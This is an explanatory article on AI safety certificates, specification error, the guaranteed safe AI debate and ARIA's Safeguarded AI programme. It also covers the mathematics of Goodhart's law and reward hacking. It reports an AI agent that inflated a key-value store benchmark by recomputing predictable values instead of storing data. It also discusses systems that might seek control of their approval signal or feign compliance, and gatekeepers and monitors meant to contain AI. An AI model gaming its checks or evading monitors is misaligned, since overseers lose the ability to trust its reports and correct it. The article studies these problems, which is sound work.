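# Certified safety and intended alignment: when a proof about a proxy fails to track what designers want

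## What a safety certificate says and what it assumes

A safety certificate is checkable evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a statistical bound, that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. The specification is the precise statement of that property, and the verifier, or checker, is the procedure that accepts or rejects a system against it. Engineers have built such certificates for operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes them for advanced AI systems.

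Designers usually use a specification as a proxy for the behaviour they want, much of which they never write down. The proxy is a property that someone can measure or prove. A proof about it can be correct even if the system does something its designers would immediately reject.

### A valid proof of a wrong program

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. It uses the language Dafny, in which users give each method a precondition (what the input must satisfy) and a postcondition (what the output must satisfy), and a verifier tries to prove that the code respects them. The method in the example is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition is "the result is not negative", and the code always returns 0.

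The method returns 0 for every list, and 0 is not negative, so the postcondition always holds. This proof is valid, and using a better verifier would not reveal a flaw in it. Yet for the list [5, 3, 7] the program returns 0, when the right answer is 7. The specification can also reject a correct program. If lists may hold negative numbers, a correct program would return −2 for [−5, −2] and fail the check.

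The same postcondition appears in a published benchmark of Dafny programs that *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined. One program computes how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only a non-negative result, and the benchmark labeled this specification "strong". The paper's tool replaced the method body with "return 0", and Dafny accepted the replacement. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

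Silva and colleagues classify specifications by the outputs they allow for a given input. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, weak if it allows more than one for some valid input, and infeasible if it allows none for some valid input. It is vacuous if no input satisfies the precondition, in which case any claim about the program is trivially provable. People also use "vacuous" more loosely for a proof whose claim is always true or of no interest. Vempaty and colleagues found that most of the proofs they checked from one AI code-writing pipeline had no postcondition.

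A specification's strength doesn't determine whether it is correct. "The result equals 0" is a strong specification, but it is useless for finding the largest number. "Return any shortest route between two towns" is weak, yet it may be exactly what the designers want.

### From intent to the running system

Several steps separate what designers want from what a deployed system does, and something can go wrong at each. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps. People have an intent and record part of it as requirements. They also describe the environment in which the program will run, and this description is the model of the world. An evaluator checks the program against the requirements under that model. The program then runs in the actual world, where the people who wanted it judge the result.

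*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) follows an older analysis by Zave and Jackson in setting two conditions. The program must meet the specification, and the specification, together with the assumptions about the environment, must entail what the stakeholders require. A proof about the code establishes only the first condition.

Specification error is a mismatch between the specification and the intended behaviour. *claimcheck* (2026) illustrates it with sorting. If a specification requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input, a method that returns an empty list would pass. The verifier receives only the formal specification, so it cannot check whether that specification matches the plain-language request behind it.

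The intended behaviour must also be defined. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Evaluators have to choose one of these meanings before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can call almost any harm unintended afterwards, and the claim that a certificate missed the designers' intent becomes impossible to refute.

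Modelling error is a mismatch between a proof's assumptions about the world and how the world actually behaves. For example, a proof that a storage system survives a crash may assume that the disk writes data out on command, but some devices do not. Similarly, a proof about source code may not hold for the deployed system, because it assumes that the compiler and hardware carry out the code correctly.

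One failure can involve both errors. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves and returns values. The agent reported about six times the throughput. It had noticed that the benchmark generated values predictably, so its program kept a seed and recomputed the values on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not include keeping arbitrary data from clients (specification error), and the test values were predictable, unlike real ones (modelling error). Fixing either error would have left the other in place.

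Checker error occurs when the verifier accepts something that does not meet the specification, even within the model. Test suites are prone to this error because they check only a sample of cases. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, in which 7.8% of the patches that counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

A proof can rule out only one of these three errors, checker error, and only if the proof system is sound and the software that checks the proof works properly. This is still useful because it removes every ordinary bug that violates the specification. Proving the program correct against a more detailed model of the world would leave open whether that model is accurate. For the same reason, *SWE-Proof* (2026), which pairs real software issues with machine-checked specifications, treats the step from informal intent to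 specification as one that no formal guarantee can cover, and checks that step with tests designed to falsify the specification.

Krentsel and colleagues give a clear example of an exception. Suppose all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is the sum of two inputs modulo 256, under fixed Boolean rules. The specification can state this exactly and the model can include every possible input, so neither introduces an error. Timing, power consumption and behaviour under heat would each need a further specification and model. The argument that the outer gaps can't be closed is therefore about open and changing settings, which attract most of the interest in certifying AI.

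### Proofs, statistical bounds and tests

Certificates differ in what they quantify over, that is, in the range of cases about which they make a claim.

A deductive proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition and every execution that the model allows, and its claim is not probabilistic. The only uncertainty is in the specification, the model and the trusted software.

A statistical bound covers a probability distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. If an evaluator draws n independent answers and finds none harmful, the standard Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound on that chance of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence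 level. A thousand harmless answers thus give an upper bound of about 0.5% at 99% confidence. The bound holds only for that prompt at those settings, including the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In the paper's worked example, none of the sampled answers were harmful at a temperature of 0.7, but four were at 1.0.

"Harmful" in this calculation means whatever the labelling procedure marks as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues allow the procedure to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The arithmetic is equally rigorous for all three, but a bound on how often banned words appear is a very different assurance from a bound on harm.

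Other statistical certificates cover prompts as well as answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the average error of an AI judge, a language model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The bound combines the judge's error on a sample with a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the judge's fine-tuning, and it holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the sample. It requires the sample and all later cases to come independently from the same distribution. In practice, the monitored model's weights, its decoding procedure, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) and the mix of prompts must all stay as they were at certification. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how easily such a condition can fail. A million safe miles by a self-driving car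 are evidence of a low failure rate only until human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

Passing a behavioural test is evidence only about the interactions in the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes such tests as measuring instruments that bound behaviour within a particular regime of evaluation. A thousand harmless answers can also support a statistical bound on future behaviour if we assume they are an independent sample of future cases, but a hand-picked test suite does not satisfy that assumption.

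Ranking the three kinds of certificate by the breadth of their claims would be a mistake, because a narrow check of the right property can be worth more than a universal proof of the wrong one. The program that always returns 0 has a proof covering every possible list, but a single test with the input [5, 3, 7] and the expected answer 7 shows that it is wrong.

### Two meanings of verified intent

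When people say that someone has verified a system's intent, they may mean that the system does what its designers intend in every situation that matters, which is a claim about behaviour. Or they may mean that the system's own aims are what they seem, so that the objective suggested by its behaviour so far is the one that would guide it in situations nobody has examined. This second claim makes no sense for a sorting routine, but it is an open question for a trained agent, because training shapes the agent's behaviour without anyone writing its objective into the code.

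*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer really wants: the mug in its new place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula the designer gives the learning algorithm, perhaps a reward for keeping clear of other objects and a penalty for slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Specification error occurs when a poor formula makes the design specification differ from the ideal one. But even when designers specify goals correctly, a system may fail to internalise them, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. For instance, training on human approval might produce a system that seeks to control the approval signal.

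It is hard to tell such cases apart by testing. Santos-Grueiro treats a system's aims as a hypothesis about how it would act across all possible interactions, and calls two hypotheses equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of observations. No rule based only on those observations can choose between equivalent hypotheses, however differently the two systems would behave outside the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, since compliance can be useful to a system with other aims.

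The two claims are logically separate. A system with exactly the aims its designers wanted may still fail through incompetence. If someone could prove that a system behaves as intended in every real situation, its aims would make no practical difference. Nobody has such a proof for a general-purpose AI agent, so evaluators check some situations and extrapolate to the rest, and that extrapolation relies on a belief about the system's aims.

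A certificate of capability supports neither claim. One set-up in which a system does X is enough to show that it can do X, but intended behaviour concerns what the system will do in all the situations it meets, including whether it does things nobody asked for. Researchers use the word propensity for what the certificate leaves out. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensity as a systematic tendency in behaviour, such as a bias or an attitude to risk, and finds that systems with similar capabilities can differ in their propensities enough to change their performance in predictable ways. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure would use dangerous tools, finds that general capability is largely independent of safe conduct.

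### Certified systems and intended systems

Let C be the set of systems that the verifier accepts, and let I be the set of systems that behave as their designers intend in the real world. The problem is the systems in C but not in I, written C \ I, which hold a certificate and do the wrong thing. Krentsel and colleagues call accepting such a system a false acceptance. The verifier can also fail to certify a system that behaves as intended, which is wasteful but seldom dangerous.

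A third set, S, contains the systems that meet the specification within the model of the world. A verifier is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification (C ⊆ S), and complete if it accepts everything that meets the specification (S ⊆ C). A sound verifier rules out checker error, so every system in C \ I is there because of specification error or modelling error. The program that always returns 0 is in C and S but not in I. A program that correctly finds the maximum of lists with negative numbers is in I but not in C or S.

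Practical proof tools aim for soundness and give up completeness. For example, Silva and colleagues tried to prove that a specification for adding neighbouring numbers in a list allowed only one output. It did, but Dafny could not prove this automatically because it did not infer that two lists with equal elements are equal, and the proof succeeded only with extra hints. Soundness is always relative to something, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) claims it for formal verification only with respect to the specification. The literature also applies both words to specifications, in contradictory ways. *VerusEval* (2026) calls a specification "sound" if it admits no wrong outputs, while *SpecRL* (2026) uses "complete" for the corresponding property, that a specification admits only what the program can produce.

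How often a certified system goes wrong depends on how candidates reach the verifier as well as on the size of C \ I. A programmer who writes a program to find the largest number, then proves that its result is never negative, will probably submit a good program. A search that tries short programs and stops at the first one accepted will submit "return 0". Sion and April make the same point about coding agents that revise their work until the visible tests pass, since any program that passes ends the loop and far more programs pass the tests than meet the specification.

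The general form of this effect is Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy and holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or an optimising process target the measure. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review the idea for language models, using Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four kinds. Roughly, the regressional kind occurs because choosing the highest scorers also favours those whose scores overstate how well they meet the goal. In the extremal kind, a relation that holds in the ordinary range can break at the extremes. In the causal kind, raising the measure directly may do nothing for the goal. In the adversarial kind, someone with other purposes may exploit the measure. Theorists have since formalised several of these effects. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against diagnosing any of the four from symptoms alone, since each requires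 evidence of its own mechanism. The score keeps rising even after it stops tracking the goal, so only an independent measurement of the goal can detect the failure.

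## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that would attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system. They first argue that testing is limited, because red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour before release, can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

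Critics mostly accept that testing is weak. They doubt that anyone can write down what the guarantee requires.

### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. Under the proposal, the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

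Ordinary program verification usually checks how a program's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a method returns the largest number in a list. With a world model, a specification can also cover consequences, such as whether an instruction to a power station leads to a blackout.

The AI system itself can stay opaque. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, explains how in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by his co-author Nora Ammann. A "gatekeeper" sits between a neural network and the world. The network must output a solution and a proof that it meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and blocks the solution if the proof fails.

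Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if implemented successfully. They rank world models from level 0, where assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and want at least level 8, where evaluators know how much of the space of possibilities a finite search has covered. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure.

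| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by intuition and preference |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules assembled from parts that AI writes and humans audit |
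| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

People write the rules by hand at both level 3 and level 6, but the rules differ in how much they cover. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can get from level 3 to level 6, and whether level 3 is worth having if they can't.

### Where specifications would come from

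Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to obtain. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Measurable proxies for harm are subject to Goodhart's law, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to constrain a system that plans well.

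They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. If a reward has no upper limit, a system can always gain by searching for a higher score, but a system that has met a threshold gains nothing more. This reduces the incentive to exploit a flawed measure, the problem Goodhart's law describes, but it doesn't ensure that the threshold captures what designers want.

The paper discusses several ways to obtain specifications. One is to learn them from data about human preferences, as in reward learning, which fits a reward function to people's choices or behaviour. For most data sources, even unlimited data would fit several reward functions. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how the data arose, and people usually can't interpret the learned function. A related method treats the human and the AI system as partners who share a reward function that only the human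 knows, so the system has to learn it from feedback. This method has many of the same difficulties.

Designers could also use a conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, they could require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world or to learn anything about it. Designers then don't have to define the exact boundary of safety, but they reject some safe systems. The loss can be large, since most useful systems have to influence something.

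Designers may also find it easier to specify the whole system than its parts. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of correct object recognition for a self-driving car's camera, but engineers can state that the car must not collide with anything.

Because any one specification may be wrong, the definition allows a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. A verifier could require the system to satisfy every specification in the set, or bound the probability that it violates one drawn from the distribution. Either approach protects against an error in one specification, but not against an omission that they all share. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two specifications give different results.

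### Missing models of physics, biology and people

Ammann answers two main critiques. One is Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. As she presents it, his central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee against physical harm needs a symbolic model of everything relevant that the AI system can affect, including human bodies and minds.
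2. Existing models of these things are simplified, approximate and uncertain, and nobody has the detailed data on starting conditions that precise predictions would require.
3. A guarantee derived from such a model is about the model, and at best it carries over to the world for short periods.

Dickson concludes that we should not expect proofs that DNA synthesis machines are safe or that chatbots never misinform, let alone guarantees against losing control of advanced AI. He cites the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

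Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but she denies that the model has to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, engineers might assume only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that is true, whatever they prove for all temperatures below 50 also holds for the actual one, and they don't need to know the exact starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly. The model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove that the specification holds for all of them.

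This answers the demand for precision in the second premise, but a model may have to be wide to be sound, and the wider it is, the fewer useful things anyone can prove with it. If the model allows people to react to a sentence in any way, including disastrously, then no chatbot that outputs any text will pass. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the other main critic, replied to Ammann that the claim to have feasible approximations that are both sound and non-vacuous is "risible". One of Ammann's own examples, a table-tennis robot, doesn't settle whether such approximations are feasible. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the contact between the soft rubber and the ball. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but as Ammann notes, it came with no certified error bound.

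Errors in the world model limit safety guarantees to short time horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only about 37% over 10,000.

Ammann's answer is a design that needs only short-term proofs. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler backup controller on standby. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks that the backup could still bring the system back to safety, so it doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe forever. If the check fails, the backup takes over. This makes sense for a machine that can slow down or return to a safe state, but it is harder to see what the backup would be for advice that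 someone has already read and followed.

The defenders give two different accounts of the DNA synthesis machine. Dickson assumes that predicting virulence would require simulating a whole body at the molecular level. Ammann proposes a narrower check. A model would pair each protein that a virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and determine whether the pair could let the virus into the cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it is a conservative specification in the sense above. It covers only viral infection, so a sequence that makes bacteria produce a toxin would need another specification.

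Omohundro, by contrast, says he never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. This is much easier to prove because the board has already made the biological judgement, so the theorem doesn't have to include any human biology.

Manipulation depends on human psychology, and one commenter asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of that psychology. Her post has a partial answer for problems with a single right solution. If the verifier also proves that the solution is unique, the AI system can only provide it or decline, so the system conveys at most one bit of its own choosing. This requires a strong specification, because if a thousand outputs are acceptable, the choice among them can carry about ten bits. Another commenter suggested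 assuming that messages of fewer than N bits are safe for people and limiting use of the system accordingly, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N and that response times could leak further information.

### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a widely used library for testing software, and attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but objects to overclaiming. He complains, for example, that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but reply that a gatekeeper checks proposed actions, so it doesn't need a theorem about the model's weights.

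His more fundamental objection is to the framework itself. A verifier can prove a system safe only relative to a world model and a specification. Anyone who doubted that the system was safe must now be convinced that the world model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. If establishing this is as hard as the original question, the framework hasn't made the problem easier. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't. His argument is about the world model and the verification, but it applies equally to the specification. Earlier in the talk, he describes substantial gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality.

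A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI argued that proofs about each module, and about the connections between modules, confine the remaining error to modelling error and specification error. Moving the problem there can still be progress, but whether it is worth the effort depends on how hard those errors are to inspect. An engineer can compare a one-line rule about a machine with the machine's purpose, but a formal definition of harm might take thousands of lines and be as hard to assess as the AI system's behaviour.

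In defence of the proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann says the same of specifications, which different people can read and dispute. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles but leaves it unclear how they translate into behaviour.

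This is a good answer to anyone who rejects certificates merely because they rest on assumptions. It's a weaker answer to Hatfield-Dodds, since a list of threats, with reasons for thinking each one likely or unlikely, also makes assumptions explicit and may take much less work. Omohundro claims that a complex system without a formal safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit whatever flaws it has. But even if he is right that a proof is necessary, a system could have one and still be dangerous.

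Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a deployed system would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. This seems mistaken. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions can reveal that it no longer is. Such a monitor can't detect a requirement missing from the specification, though, because the system can then cause harm while every observation matches the model.

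### The trade between narrow and broad specifications

Ammann's main reply about specifications is that they need only define the states a system must avoid in one particular setting, not everything people value. Engineers can specify performance separately. She recommends the approach for domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and says it isn't promising for chatbots.

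Suppose a valve feeds gas from a tank into a line rated for 8 bar, and the specification says that the valve is never open while the tank pressure exceeds 8 bar. The sensor is accurate to within 0.2 bar, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second, the controller takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, and the valve needs 0.3 seconds to close. The controller opens the valve, or leaves it open, only when the reading is at most 7.6 bar. At the last acceptable reading, the true pressure is at most 7.8 bar. The valve may stay open for another 0.4 seconds, during which the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar. The pressure therefore never exceeds 8 bar while the valve is open, which proves that the controller meets the specification.

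An engineer can read this specification in a few seconds and test each assumption on the equipment. But a controller that never opens the valve also satisfies it. For a relief valve, which must open to let gas out when the pressure gets too high, the same specification would be dangerously wrong. The designers can add a performance requirement, such as opening the valve on request whenever the true pressure is below 7 bar. The original controller also meets this requirement. The certificate still doesn't cover whether the gas is the right gas, or whether the person requesting it should have it.

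Suppose an assistant that must "do no harm" is advising a patient about a drug. Over a year, the drug reduces the patient's risk of a stroke from 4% to 2% but causes serious bleeding in 1% of cases, and nobody suffers both. One formal version of the rule forbids advice that causes a serious injury with a probability above 0.5%. Recommending the drug breaks this rule because of the bleeding. The assistant can satisfy it by saying nothing, even though that leaves the patient with a 4% risk of serious injury instead of 3%.

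A second version compares the total risk with what would happen if the assistant said nothing. Recommending the drug now passes, since 3% is less than 4%. But lying about the patient's test results to frighten them into taking the drug would also pass, because the physical outcome is the same. Requiring both versions would rule out the lie, but it would also rule out the honest recommendation. A distribution over the two would not help, since neither includes a requirement of honesty. The designers would have to add a definition of deception, and then perhaps one of undue pressure. They would also need a world model that predicts whether this patient will follow the advice.

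Narrow specifications are therefore easier to get right because they leave most of what people want to other safeguards. The valve rule can state one requirement accurately while leaving out much of what a good plant does. Even narrow specifications can be wrong, and people have found faulty ones in verified software, but a reader has a fair chance of spotting a mistake in one sentence about a valve. With the drug advice, each repair changes which behaviour passes, and there is no obvious test for when the repairs are complete. Some 2026 work proves properties of the software around a model but does not cover truthfulness or manipulation.

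Hatfield-Dodds finds this retreat to narrow domains frustrating. He says advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when discussing importance. He adds that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann responds that narrow guarantees could matter a great deal if there are enough of them in the right places. Verified software, power grids and water systems would be harder for a hostile person or a rogue AI to attack. A repeatable method for producing narrow certificates could also cover many domains, even if no single certificate were general.

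That is a plausible case for making infrastructure more resilient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a certificate could show a general-purpose AI system behaves as intended. A controller could keep every power line within its limits and still cut off the wrong neighbourhood in a shortage. Another commenter, who has also worked on generating programs automatically, asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work involves tasks whose soundness and uniqueness can be formally verified. The comparison with unproved methods depends heavily on the answer, and neither side has a good estimate.

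### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59m to test the proposal in practice. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed building a gatekeeper and demonstrating it in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple wanted to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, so the programme would build a tool to help experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of, say, a power grid or an epidemic.

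The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the needed abilities soon anyway. In January 2026 he was more pessimistic about assurance in general, telling the Guardian, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

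Ammann has taken over as programme director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moves the £18m meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. *Safeguarded AI* reports that ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

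On specifications, the new thesis comes close to Hatfield-Dodds's objection. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore aims to produce a formal language for specifications, including ones that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. It also aims to produce tools that help people state their requirements and that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications and verification can reflect societal values.

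These are mostly still aims. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, which is groundwork for specifications in that field. Neither the May thesis nor the programme's page reports a finished specification language or a test of whether the auditing tools help people notice that a specification is wrong.

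## Mathematical results on optimising a proxy

A numerical example shows how much a search can change the value of a certificate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems behave as intended. The verifier is sound, and the specification admits all 100 plus 1% of the other 900. The verifier then certifies 109 systems, of which 9, or about 8%, do not behave as intended.

Now suppose a search revises rejected candidates until more of them pass, which raises the 1% to 50%. The verifier now certifies 550 systems, of which 450 (82%) do the wrong thing. The specification and the verifier haven't changed, and every proof is valid.

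In general, if a fraction p of the candidates are as intended and a fraction q of the others also pass, the unintended share of the certified systems is (1 − p)q / (p + (1 − p)q). With p at 10%, this share reaches half when q is about 11%. The developer can't determine the share from the number of certificates. If the revisions had properly repaired 441 of the faulty candidates, and 9 faulty ones still passed, the verifier would also certify 550 systems, but fewer than 2% would be faulty.

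### Targets and constraints

The search in this example uses the certificate as its target. A developer can instead use it as a constraint, by maximising something else, such as speed or profit, over certified systems only. The search can still find higher scores through whatever the specification leaves out, although this approach looks safer because merely passing the verifier does not raise the score.

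Suppose the developer deploys the fastest of the original 109 certified systems. If speed is unrelated to whether a system behaves as intended, the chance of deploying a wrong one is 8%. But the nine wrong systems may be wrong because they skip work that nobody thought to require. If they take 1 millisecond and the others take at least 10, the developer will always deploy a wrong one. Even one such system among the 109 would guarantee this. The AI agent that sped up a key-value store is an example. It was optimising throughput subject to the requirements, and it recomputed predictable values instead of storing them.

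A thorough search of the certified set C for the highest value of the objective f ends outside the intended set I whenever some system in C \ I scores higher than every system in C ∩ I. Only the highest score in each group matters, so a low share of wrong systems in C gives little protection. The search ends safely if C \ I is empty, which a conservative specification can achieve, or if f falls enough when a system does the wrong thing. An unstated requirement also does no harm if meeting it does not lower f.

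Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a related theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that include only some of the features that matter. If each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the last and requires giving up more of the other features, optimising the proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low, because optimisation keeps shifting resources away from the features that the proxy omits.

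### Four mechanisms, applied to verifiers

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, each of which can affect a verifier.

Regressional effects require only noise and selection. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a system, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and runs 100 random tests on each. A version passes all its tests with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so about six versions will pass. The Clopper-Pearson method gives each of these an upper bound of 3.6% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, and all six bounds are false. The method works for a version picked before the tests, but the developer picked these six because of their results. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of agents, describes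 the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat. Fresh tests on the six versions would expose the problem here.

An extremal effect occurs when the search leaves the range in which the proxy was accurate. Suppose engineers test a motor at loads of up to 1 unit and conclude that its temperature rises by 20 degrees per unit of load. The true rise at load x is 20x + 0.5x³, so their rule is off by only half a degree at a load of 1. A verifier that uses the rule certifies any load with a predicted rise of at most 80 degrees. A search for the most powerful certified setting picks a load of 4, where the actual rise is 112 degrees, 32 more than the rule predicts.

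Causal effects arise when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Handwritten programs with many proved assertions may be more reliable, because careful programmers write more assertions and make fewer mistakes. If a company demands fifty proved assertions per file, its programmers can add fifty statements of the form x = x, which raises the count without making the programmers more careful.

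An adversarial effect needs another party with its own goals. Suppose a customer always buys the fastest certified program, and a supplier wants to plant a back door that the specification doesn't rule out. The supplier submits many certified programs but speeds up only those with a back door. By choosing the fastest program, the customer then chooses one with a back door, even though speed and back doors are unrelated in the rest of the market. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, which concerns the corruption of social indicators and is related to Goodhart's law, has this structure.

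### Proxies that are safe to improve

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, to earn a high expected reward. Skalse and colleagues asked when switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), meaning that π is better than π′ by the proxy but worse by the true reward.

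Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, and ignores the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because cleaning only the attic 60% of the time scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1.

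Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if they rank its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, and two such sums with different relative weights will disagree about some small change in those frequencies. The result also holds for the set of near-optimal policies, because it includes such variations too. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable pair of reward functions that rank the policies differently and neither of which gives every policy the same value.

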